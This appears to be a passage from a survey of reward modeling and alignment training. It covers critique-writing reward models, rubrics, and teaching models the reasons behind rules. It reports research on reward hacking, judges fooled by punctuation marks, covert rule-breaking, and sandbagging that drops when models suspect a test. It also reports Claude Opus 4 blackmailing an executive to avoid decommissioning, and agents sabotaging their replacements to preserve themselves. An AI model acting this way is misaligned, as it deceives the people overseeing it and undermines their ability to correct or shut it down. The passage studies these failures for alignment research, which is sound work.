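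The formula doesn't include the person's reasons. One person may choose A because its fare is refundable and another because its confirmation message is friendlier, but both choices produce the same training example. *R1-Reward* (2025) points out that standard reward models leave annotators' explanations unused even when a dataset contains them. The model learns what the preferred outputs have in common from the choices alone, and length or formatting may fit the data almost as well as substance does.

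### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure. If the preferred bookings in the training data tended to have longer confirmation messages, the reward model may overrate length. The agent can score higher by writing longer messages while still buying the wrong fare. The more the agent trains, the more of these errors it is likely to find.

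Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this in a controlled comparison in *R-Align*. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and the other with RRM-32B. The two reward models differed by at most 0.6 points in how accurately they picked the better answer on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. But on tests of science, coding, conversation and instruction following, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the other copy's performance collapsed.

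### Scoring each step

A reward model can also score each step of a solution, which gives more detail than a single score but less than a full critique. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared training on feedback about each step with training on feedback about only the final answer, using grade-school math problems. Both methods produced about the same share of right answers, but models trained only on final answers more often reached them through faulty reasoning. For "Let's Verify Step by Step" (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from many attempts on 78% of competition problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers.

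Step scores have had a mixed record since. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model listed them among its unsuccessful attempts, because steps are hard to define and check, and agents learn to exploit a model that scores them. Many developers therefore reward only the final result when a program can check it. Interest in step scores has shifted to long agent tasks, where a single score is least informative.

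### Writing a critique before the score

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built an early reward model that writes before it scores, called CLoud. They trained it in four stages:

1. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, compares pairs of answers, picks the better one and writes a detailed critique of each.
2. A smaller model learns to reproduce those critiques.
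3. The smaller model writes its own critiques of the same answers, which replace the originals in the training data.
4. An extra output layer learns to turn the request, the answer and the model's own critique into a score.

The final stage minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,c^+)-r(x,y^-,c^-)\big)+\lambda L_{\text{critique}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the function in the preference formula, $x$ is the request, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ are their critiques. The second term keeps the model able to write critiques.

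On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, CLoud beat reward models that scored answers directly by 4.7 points with 8 billion parameters and 5.8 points with 70 billion. The benefit was smaller when the researchers used the scores to choose the best of 16 answers. Compared with the direct scorers' choices, CLoud's choices won 1.8 points more of their comparisons with another model's answers at 8 billion parameters and 0.9 points more at 70 billion. Stage 3 was essential because, in use, the output layer has to score from the small model's critiques. When it learned from the large model's critiques instead, accuracy dropped considerably.

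Bad critiques can make a reward model worse. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques from different models to the training data for a reward model based on LLaMA-7B. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 55% to 75% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, but fell to 43% with critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

### Combining several critiques

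A reward model that writes critiques can write many different ones for the same answer and combine the resulting scores, whereas a conventional reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, designed DeepSeek-GRM to do this. For each request, the model writes a set of principles, uses them to critique the answers, and writes a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of +1 if the best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. This stage uses no reference critiques.

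To judge two bookings, the model might write three critiques that score them 8 and 6, 7 and 7, and 6 and 5. The totals are 21 and 18, so the first booking wins even though one critique rated them equally. A second reward model can also discard the half of the critiques that look least reliable.

Liu and colleagues trained the rival methods on the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, with compatible data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

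| Reward model | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

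With one critique, DeepSeek-GRM scored 1.3 points higher on average than the score-only model. Sampling more critiques and filtering them added another 2.9 points, but the filter is a reward model that returns only a number. The score-only model was clearly better on PPE Correctness, a set of tasks with checkable answers. Writing reasons therefore seems to help more with judging open-ended quality than with judging correctness, at least for a model that can't reliably solve the problem itself.

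CLoud, by contrast, gained only 0.3 points from eight critiques. Liu and colleagues noticed that its critiques varied a lot while its scores hardly changed. This suggests that the score depended little on the critique's content. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes critiques in models like CLoud as mainly a by-product of the score rather than usable advice for improving the answer.

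### Reading the answer twice

A critique can also be too general. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that an existing reward model spread its analysis thinly over many criteria. The paper's Branch-and-Rethink model works in two turns. In the first, it selects a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems. In the second, it rereads both answers with those problems in mind and chooses one. GRPO trains both turns on whether the final choice is right, with a heavy penalty for breaking the required format.

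| Reward model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average | Seconds per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | Score only | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Critique | 86.0 | 72.7 | 69.0 | 75.9 | – |
| RRM, 32B | Critique | 91.2 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 81.7 | – |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 8B | Two turns | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 | 9.5 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 14B | Two turns | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 | 15.9 |

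The biggest gap is on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model detects small errors and ignores style. The models in the table differ in base model and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of writing reasons. Ablations give better evidence that the second turn helps. Removing it lowered the 14-billion-parameter version's score on RMB by 3.7 points, and keeping it without the first turn's list of problems was also worse than the full method. Accuracy declined with three or four turns, perhaps because the model began to report errors that weren't there.

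Jiao and colleagues also tried rewarding the first turn separately, a form of step scoring. This nearly doubled the computation required and produced signals too erratic for stable training. When they dropped the format check, the model learned to skip the reasoning and write only its choice, because a correct choice earned the same reward with or without reasoning.

The 14-billion-parameter model takes about 60 times as long per comparison as the 70-billion-parameter scalar model. Developers can avoid some of the delay by scoring attempts while the agent generates new ones, but the scoring still takes the same amount of computation.

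### Written criteria

Another way to bring reasons into a score is to write them down beforehand. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a list of criteria for each request. A judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is a weighted combination, such as

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, this is the ordinary reward of 0 or 1.

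For the airline, a developer might give a weight of 5 to booking a refundable fare, 3 to stating the refund terms and 2 to getting an explicit yes from the customer. An agent that does everything except ask for confirmation scores 0.8, whereas it would get full marks if the developer checked only the reservations database. But an agent that buys a non-refundable ticket, explains the terms and gets a yes still scores 0.5. A developer who considers a refundable fare essential would have to make it a condition for any reward.

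The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes using rubrics to supplement checkable rewards, as well as to replace them where no check exists. One project it covers used checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Another used rubrics to penalize invalid steps in mathematical solutions that had correct answers, which a reward based only on the final answer can't do.

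The choice of criteria can affect a judge's accuracy. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own principles before judging difficult chat answers, its accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. It rose to 77.8% when they kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts. This filter relied on already knowing the correct verdicts, so the result indicates how much good criteria could help but doesn't provide a way to find them.

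### People's explanations as training data

People can also explain what they like in their own words, and a program can infer a reward function from the explanations. For *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers, Ho and colleagues recruited 104 pairs of people to play a game in which one player steered a robot to collect colored shapes. The other player could see what each shape was worth and commented after each of ten rounds.

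The researchers assumed that a comment's sentiment reflects the total value of the features it refers to. "Good job" refers to whatever the robot just collected, "top left would have been better" refers to the objects in that corner, and a comment about pink squares refers to pink squares anywhere. Each comment therefore updates the estimated value of particular colors and shapes.

They then paired 148 new participants with three artificial learners. The best one achieved 42.8% of the maximum score, close to the 44.3% achieved by human learners, who could also see their running score. This learner treated the words "pink circles" on their own as praise, and treated features nobody mentioned as unimportant. A learner without these two assumptions achieved 34.7%, and a small neural network achieved 35.0%.

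The study did not train a learner on numerical scores, but general praise and criticism work in much the same way. The best learner scored 50.4% on a separate set of test levels when it received only praise and criticism, and 58.2% when it received only descriptions of what was valuable. But the descriptions were harder to learn from, and the learner without the extra assumptions scored only 40.6% when it received only descriptions.

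*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) used a language model to interpret the comments, so people could refer to particular moments. In the main experiment, 26 participants watched an agent move through a grid and tried to steer it onto a hidden ten-step path. The language model turned each comment into labels for individual squares. Each square starts with a 50% estimated chance of being on the path. One positive label raises that estimate to 75%, and one negative label lowers it to 25%. The agent then takes the path with the highest total.

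After four comments, the agent followed the path perfectly in 25.5% of runs. It never did so after four comparisons between pairs of paths, or after four rounds of the true total score for the whole path. When given the true reward for every square it visited, it followed the path perfectly in 25.0% of runs. One advantage of comments over the other signals was that a person could write "go above the clock" about a square the agent had never visited.

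That result required giving participants two paragraphs of instructions on what the agent could understand. Without these instructions, participants wrote comments such as "follow the gray path until you reach the star", although the agent could see neither the path nor the star, and no run was perfect.

In two further tasks, the agent received ten pieces of feedback. With comments, a simulated robot arm increased its reward by 40% and got much closer to its target than with comparisons. An agent learning to make an orange X on one face of a Rubik's Cube succeeded with comments but made no real progress with comparisons. With the true reward, it got stuck at three of the five squares, a problem that a person could see and correct by telling it which corner was wrong.

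All three environments are small, and comments like "go above the clock" include some instruction, which a comparison can't provide. For language models, people's explanations may need editing before they are used for training. *MM-RLHF* (2025) found that annotators' brief notes did little to improve a critique-writing reward model, and trained it on expanded versions instead.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

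A reward model that writes reasons can still choose the better answer for a bad reason. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and practical, and the other is a cold paragraph about the amygdala. The reward model prefers the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that the answer uses a bulleted list. If that is what the model rewards, an agent trained on its scores will learn to write lists.

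They measured how often this happens by comparing the reasons behind right verdicts with reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations, the reasons from RRM-32B, the reward model whose agent had collapsed, failed to match in 59% of cases. Qwen3-14B's failed in 40%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, had rates of about 12% when they reasoned at length before answering. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 6%, but it had also prepared the reference reasons and judged the matches.

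*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, which picked the better answer about equally often. In one case, the user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert preferred the second answer, partly because the first exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. Both models chose the second answer too, but o3 cited both problems, while o3-mini praised the answer's emoji and a heading that claimed it was under 100 characters. o3-mini hadn't checked this, so an agent could have earned its approval by adding the heading to a text of any length.

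### Training the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues tested whether rewarding a reward model for better reasons improves its verdicts, which it shouldn't if the reasons only accompany the score. They trained two versions of each model with GRPO. One was rewarded for the right verdict. The other had that reward multiplied by a measure of how well its reasons matched the human expert's, so it needed both. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison without reference reasons. The table shows average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a test of judging difficult reasoning.

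| Study | Base model | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.2% | 54.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 60.9% | 64.1% |

Training on reasons improved the verdicts in every case, but training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, verdict-only training raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%. That share fell almost to zero when reasons counted toward the reward. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the model's verdicts stopped following from its reasoning.

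Part of the gain may come from information in the human explanations, which only the second version received. Matching those explanations is also an imperfect standard, since a valid reason can differ from the one an expert wrote. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) also trains reward models on human critiques, and it breaks each generated critique into single claims before matching them.

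Sun and colleagues score critiques without reference reasons. They check whether the evidence is true, whether it covers the important differences between the answers, and whether it supports the verdict. The quality score is the cube root of the product of the three results, so one serious flaw lowers it more than it would lower an average. A critique rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, while its average is 0.63. When several critiques reach the same correct verdict, the reward model learns to prefer the best-supported one. It still learns from other models' judgments, because GPT-4o wrote some of the candidate critiques and a language model listed the important differences.

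Better reasons also led to better agents. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different reward models and averaged its results on eight benchmarks.

| Reward model | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The agent scored 53.9 before training. Verdict-only training improved the smaller reward model's accuracy on two of three benchmarks, but the agent did slightly worse with that model than with the untrained version. Across all the reward models tested, the agent's results correlated at 0.92 or higher with how often a model gave the right verdict with matching reasons, and at 0.38 or lower with accuracy alone. These correlations come from only a handful of models.

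Most of the agent's improvement came in open-ended conversation. On AIME25, a mathematics contest, its score fell from 67.6% to 58.3% with the smaller verdict-trained reward model and to 64.2% with the one trained on reasons, so better reasons reduced this loss but did not prevent it. When Wang and colleagues trained an agent with their larger reward models, its score also rose more in creative writing, from 62.0% to 69.1%, than on hard technical prompts, where the rise from 19.1% to 21.2% was within the margin of error.

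### Judges that accept empty answers

A reward model can be exploitable even if it is rarely wrong. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave language model judges answers with almost no content, including single punctuation marks. GPT-4o accepted punctuation as a correct answer up to 35% of the time, depending on the dataset. Models trained specifically as judges accepted these answers less often, but still accepted some.

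Suppose an agent solves 10% of its problems honestly, and its judge accepts a punctuation mark as an answer 35% of the time. The agent would receive more than three times as much reward, on average, for writing the mark as for trying to solve the problem. Reinforcement learning would reinforce that habit once the agent happened to try it. The paper's own judges, called Master-RMs, almost never accepted such answers, so training the judge can fix this particular flaw.

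Many judges also change their verdict when the two answers swap places, even though the order is irrelevant. Sun and colleagues counted a verdict as right only if it was right in both orders, and by that measure their training raised accuracy by up to 14.8 points over the original models. They hadn't trained on swapped pairs, so the judges probably improved by relying more on evidence.

### What the agent gains and loses when it receives only a number

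The agent receives only a score, however good the critique is, and this has practical advantages. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use a score, and developers can average the scores of 32 critiques much more easily than they can merge 32 texts. The agent doesn't need to understand the critique, which matters for small models that make poor use of written feedback. A false claim in a critique can distort the score, but the agent doesn't learn to repeat the claim, as it can when it trains on written rationales. People can still read the critiques to find out why a score was high.

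A graded score can also give GRPO something to learn from when every attempt fails. If a reward model scores four failed bookings 3, 2, 5 and 2 out of 10, the mean is 3 and the third attempt has an advantage of +2. This helps only if the third attempt was closer to a correct booking. If it was only more polite, training makes the agent more polite without making it better at booking.

The agent can't learn what to change from the score alone, even when the critique behind it mentions the missed refund terms. Text2Grad's rewards for individual phrases preserve some information about where the critique applies, but not its advice. Losing that advice can hurt performance considerably. In the customer service experiments by Hong and colleagues, the smaller model did much better when it could read the critiques and revise its actions than when the critiques were used only to rank its options.

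## Teaching the reasons behind rules of conduct

An airline can require its agent to get an explicit yes before booking a ticket, but it can't write a rule for every situation. Suppose a customer whose flight closes in two minutes types "whatever works, hurry". If the agent knows only the rule, it has to guess whether that counts as a yes. It has a better basis for deciding if it also knows the reason for the rule, which is that customers shouldn't pay for something they didn't choose.

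Developers of general-purpose models have the same problem on a larger scale, and they worry most about situations nobody has written a test or a reward for. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave, Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Researchers at both companies have trained models on text that explains such rules. They usually compare this with training on good behavior without the explanations, so most of these experiments don't compare reasons with scalar rewards.

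### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published "Deliberative Alignment", which describes a method they used in the safety training of the company's o-series reasoning models. Earlier models had mostly learned safety rules indirectly, by imitating acceptable answers or earning rewards for them. Deliberative alignment taught the text of the rules:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules. It writes a reasoning trace that discusses the rules, then an answer.
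2. A second model, which can also read the rules, scores the results, and the researchers keep the good ones.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write the same trace and answer from the request alone, so it has to recall the rules.
4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules scores new answers. The judge doesn't see the reasoning trace, because rewarding the trace could teach the model to write reasoning that only looks good.

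Step 3 uses written reasons and step 4 uses a scalar reward. When Guan and colleagues left out either step, the results fell between those of the full method and those of no such training, so the full result required both. The reward came from a judge that was given the rules, so even the version without step 3 depended on written rules.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, used the method to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. In a wide range of tests unlike the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model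 believes the situation is real.

### Refusals with and without ethical reasoning

Anthropic's Claude 4 models failed a different set of tests. In one fictional scenario, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of how it addressed the problem.

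The longer research report, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the failures mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. In an unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in similar stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

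Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios similar to the tests. Each one gave Claude a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude declined and used them for supervised fine-tuning. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt and removed that instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans.

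The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in test-like scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals written with the extra instruction | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More refusals written with the extra instruction | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
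| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting step | – | 19% |

The training data in both the second and third rows shows an agent refusing to do wrong, but the third row's data reduced misbehavior far more. The difference remained when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. Selecting transcripts by their scores from a preference model, the kind of reward model used in RLHF, was even less effective than the second row's method. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was bad at judging proper conduct in these scenarios.

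They conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. In one of their examples, a refusal written without the extra instruction, an agent that inspects boats considers sabotaging a rival system. It spends most of its answer on its goals and the rival's flaws, and rejects sabotage in one sentence. In another example, written with the instruction, an agent facing an unfair performance comparison points out that changing the data would be falsification, then plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

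These two agents also behave differently. The second reports a problem openly, as the instruction required, so the third row's data may have taught better conduct as well as better reasons. A cleaner test would compare the same transcripts with and without the ethical reasoning. Anthropic's short account says the better answers were rewritten to include deliberation about values, whereas the longer report says they were sampled with different instructions, but either method changes more than whether a reason is present.

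Both sets of refusals served as supervised fine-tuning data, and the preference model only selected examples, so the experiment also doesn't compare written reasons with scalar reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues mention using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, and seeing similar effects. A well-designed reward might therefore have achieved much of the same improvement.

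### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve a model's test results without improving its behavior elsewhere. Training on refusals in test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior on Anthropic's broader automated audit, which covers many other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

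Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act on more of the network without human approval, because recent attacks have moved faster than staff could respond. The current limit was set after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a new limit, explains why that decision should involve the grid's operators and leadership, and suggests faster approval procedures and different limits for reversible actions.

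The researchers produced these conversations as follows:

1. Claude takes a principle from the constitution and invents a situation in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.
2. It writes the user's message, then revises it to make it more realistic.
3. It drafts an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution.
4. It rereads the conversation next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

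Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehavior on the three tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of refusals in test-like scenarios. The advice-trained model also did best on the broader audit. These results are stronger evidence that the model learned a principle, because its training data contained no agent tempted to save itself. On the blackmail test, the model considered five options, including exposing the affair to the company's leadership, and accepted the shutdown because the company had followed a legitimate process.

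Skipping the final step, rewriting the answer, raised misbehavior to 19%, while skipping the revision of the user's message raised it only to 2%, which was within the margin of error. The answers probably contained some ethical reasoning even before they were rewritten, because the model that wrote them had been told to follow the constitution. The quality of the reasons therefore seems to matter more than their presence, as it did when agents explained an expert's actions with or without seeing the alternatives.

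The procedure resembles self-distillation because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its answers with access to the constitution and then learned to give them without it. Unlike in SDPO, the model learned from complete answers it had rewritten, and the privileged information was a set of principles instead of the solution to one problem.

### Documents, stories and later reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on documents about the constitution that resemble ordinary internet text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. They added fictional stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes how it reaches its decisions. None of this text showed Claude how to handle the test scenarios, but training on a large collection of it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

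Training on the stories doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because many of the stories also show an AI handling criticism calmly or setting healthy boundaries, and the researchers don't know whether those details matter. Any collection of stories about kind and ethical AIs might work equally well.

To test whether improvements from supervised training last through later reinforcement learning, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning, and the other three had first been trained on constitutional documents. All four then received the same reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behavior. Every version improved, and those that started out better aligned remained better aligned than the others.

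That is a favorable test, because the rewards encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in tasks that reward it, and they regard them as a supplement to good reinforcement learning. Developers still have to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

### The same demonstrations, two different lessons

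Demonstrations, like rewards, often fit more than one principle. Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations can determine which principle an agent learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues later found a similar effect in language models.

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining, when a model learns to predict general text, and fine-tuning, when it learns to act as an assistant. Li and colleagues used this stage to train models on synthetic documents that discuss what a set of rules requires and why, then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations.

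Their simplest experiment used demonstrations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap or because it is associated with America, and the demonstrations fit either reason. The researchers gave one copy of Llama-3.1-8B a set of documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and gave another copy documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

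The first copy then preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The reasons determined what the model learned from ambiguous examples. Documents alone had a weaker effect than documents followed by demonstrations.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on scenarios in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Their documents explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations without tools.

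| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The figures are rates of harmful behavior. The middle row copies the supervised stage of deliberative alignment but omits its reinforcement learning, so it isn't a test of OpenAI's full method. With enough demonstrations, that baseline caught up on Qwen3-32B, where both approaches brought harmful behavior close to zero. The documents seem to make training more efficient, but it isn't clear whether they also improve the final result. They dealt directly with self-preservation, the motive the test was designed to provoke, so the experiment doesn't show how well such training transfers to unrelated misconduct.

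### Explaining rules or adding more of them

To improve an AI's behavior, a developer could explain the existing rules or write more detailed ones. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using three documents built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the values behind them, and the third instead added more specific subrules until it was as long as the second. The amount of training data was the same for each.

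Both additions reduced harmful behavior, so explanations aren't the only way to improve a bare list of rules. But explanations had an advantage with one failure that Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. For example, an agent might use a rule about protecting the company as a reason to sabotage its own replacement.

| Rules in the documents | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
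|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

The comparison between the second and third rows is one of the best controls in this line of research because both rows contain extra text about the same rules. Knowing a rule's purpose makes it harder for an agent to apply the rule in a way that defeats that purpose.

### Two percent of the demonstrations

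Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, asked what happens when the later demonstrations are less helpful. They invented a trading world in which the model assigns crews to voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter, under which work goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, with several rules for breaking ties. Another set described dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew.

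Every model was then trained on 8,192 demonstrations. When the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice in all of them, the earlier documents determined how the model handled later conflicts between the two. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on documents about it. But when 164 of the demonstrations (2%) favored the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. This happened even though it had trained on 190 million tokens of documents, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making a profit.

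The model's inference was reasonable in one respect. The cheapest crew was the right answer in every demonstration, while the charter did not explain 2% of them, and a model that learns from examples should choose the motive that fits them all. The result is worrying because real training sets contain mistakes and rewards for other goals, some of which will conflict with the principles a developer wants to teach.

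The documents also gave only limited help with rules that the demonstrations left out. The researchers demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. For the other two, reading about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described those clauses without showing anyone follow them. These results may underestimate the value of reasons, because a model that understands why an airline asks for confirmation might work out what to do in a new case, but it couldn't work out an arbitrary tie-breaking rule that way.

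Replacing supervised fine-tuning with GRPO weakened the effect further. In a version of Gemma 4 that answered without a reasoning trace, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised training but only 8 points after GRPO. When the model did write a trace, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Most of these experiments used one run per condition, and the main setting is artificial, but they still show that a model can recall and endorse a principle without acting on it.

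### Alignment training that stays narrow

Reinforcement learning for reasoning can also erase the effect of training on documents. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and another on the same number about AIs that choose badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned mathematics, coding and general reasoning, without safety training.

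On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. On average, they did not differ significantly on agentic tests, which included checks for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding problems. On one set of difficult ethical trade-offs, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read about well-behaved ones.

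Unlike Kutasov and colleagues, OpenAI used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers rather than harmless behavior. It also didn't follow the documents with demonstrations of good conduct, which Li and colleagues had found necessary for the full effect. The documents were fictional scenarios that did not explain a set of rules. OpenAI therefore showed only that one kind of document is not enough by itself, and its researchers remain interested in other kinds.

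Anthropic's own researchers have become more cautious too. In December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This judgment applies to alignment training in general. It doesn't contradict the advice experiment, but it suggests that transfer as broad as that experiment's is hard to achieve reliably.

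Success on the original tests is also limited evidence. According to Anthropic's short account, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the 2025 study that introduced these scenarios, the model misbehaved more when it stated that the scenario was real than when it stated that the scenario was a test. By summer 2026, Anthropic was running new simulations to look for other failures in models from six developers, including its own.

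OpenAI has nevertheless moved in the same direction. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the company's rules around five values, so that models can use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The cheese experiment illustrates the difficulty, since a model can't learn which value should prevail from an example that fits all of them.

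### Reasons as explicit rules

All these methods store reasons in a network's weights, where nobody can check whether the model will use them. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping the reasons outside the network as a list of rules with priorities. A person corrects the agent one case at a time, and the agent updates the list.

Their example is a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, and the robot may push them off if it moves forward. People also fall into the water and drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot should learn two rules and a priority:

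$$\delta_1: B \to \text{wait} \qquad \delta_2: D \to \text{rescue} \qquad \delta_1 < \delta_2$$

Here $B$ means that someone is on the bridge and $D$ means that someone is drowning. Each rule links a fact to the action it is a reason for. The last expression gives priority to the rescue when the robot can't do both. The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty, who treats reasons as default rules that stronger reasons can override.

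At each step, the agent does the following:

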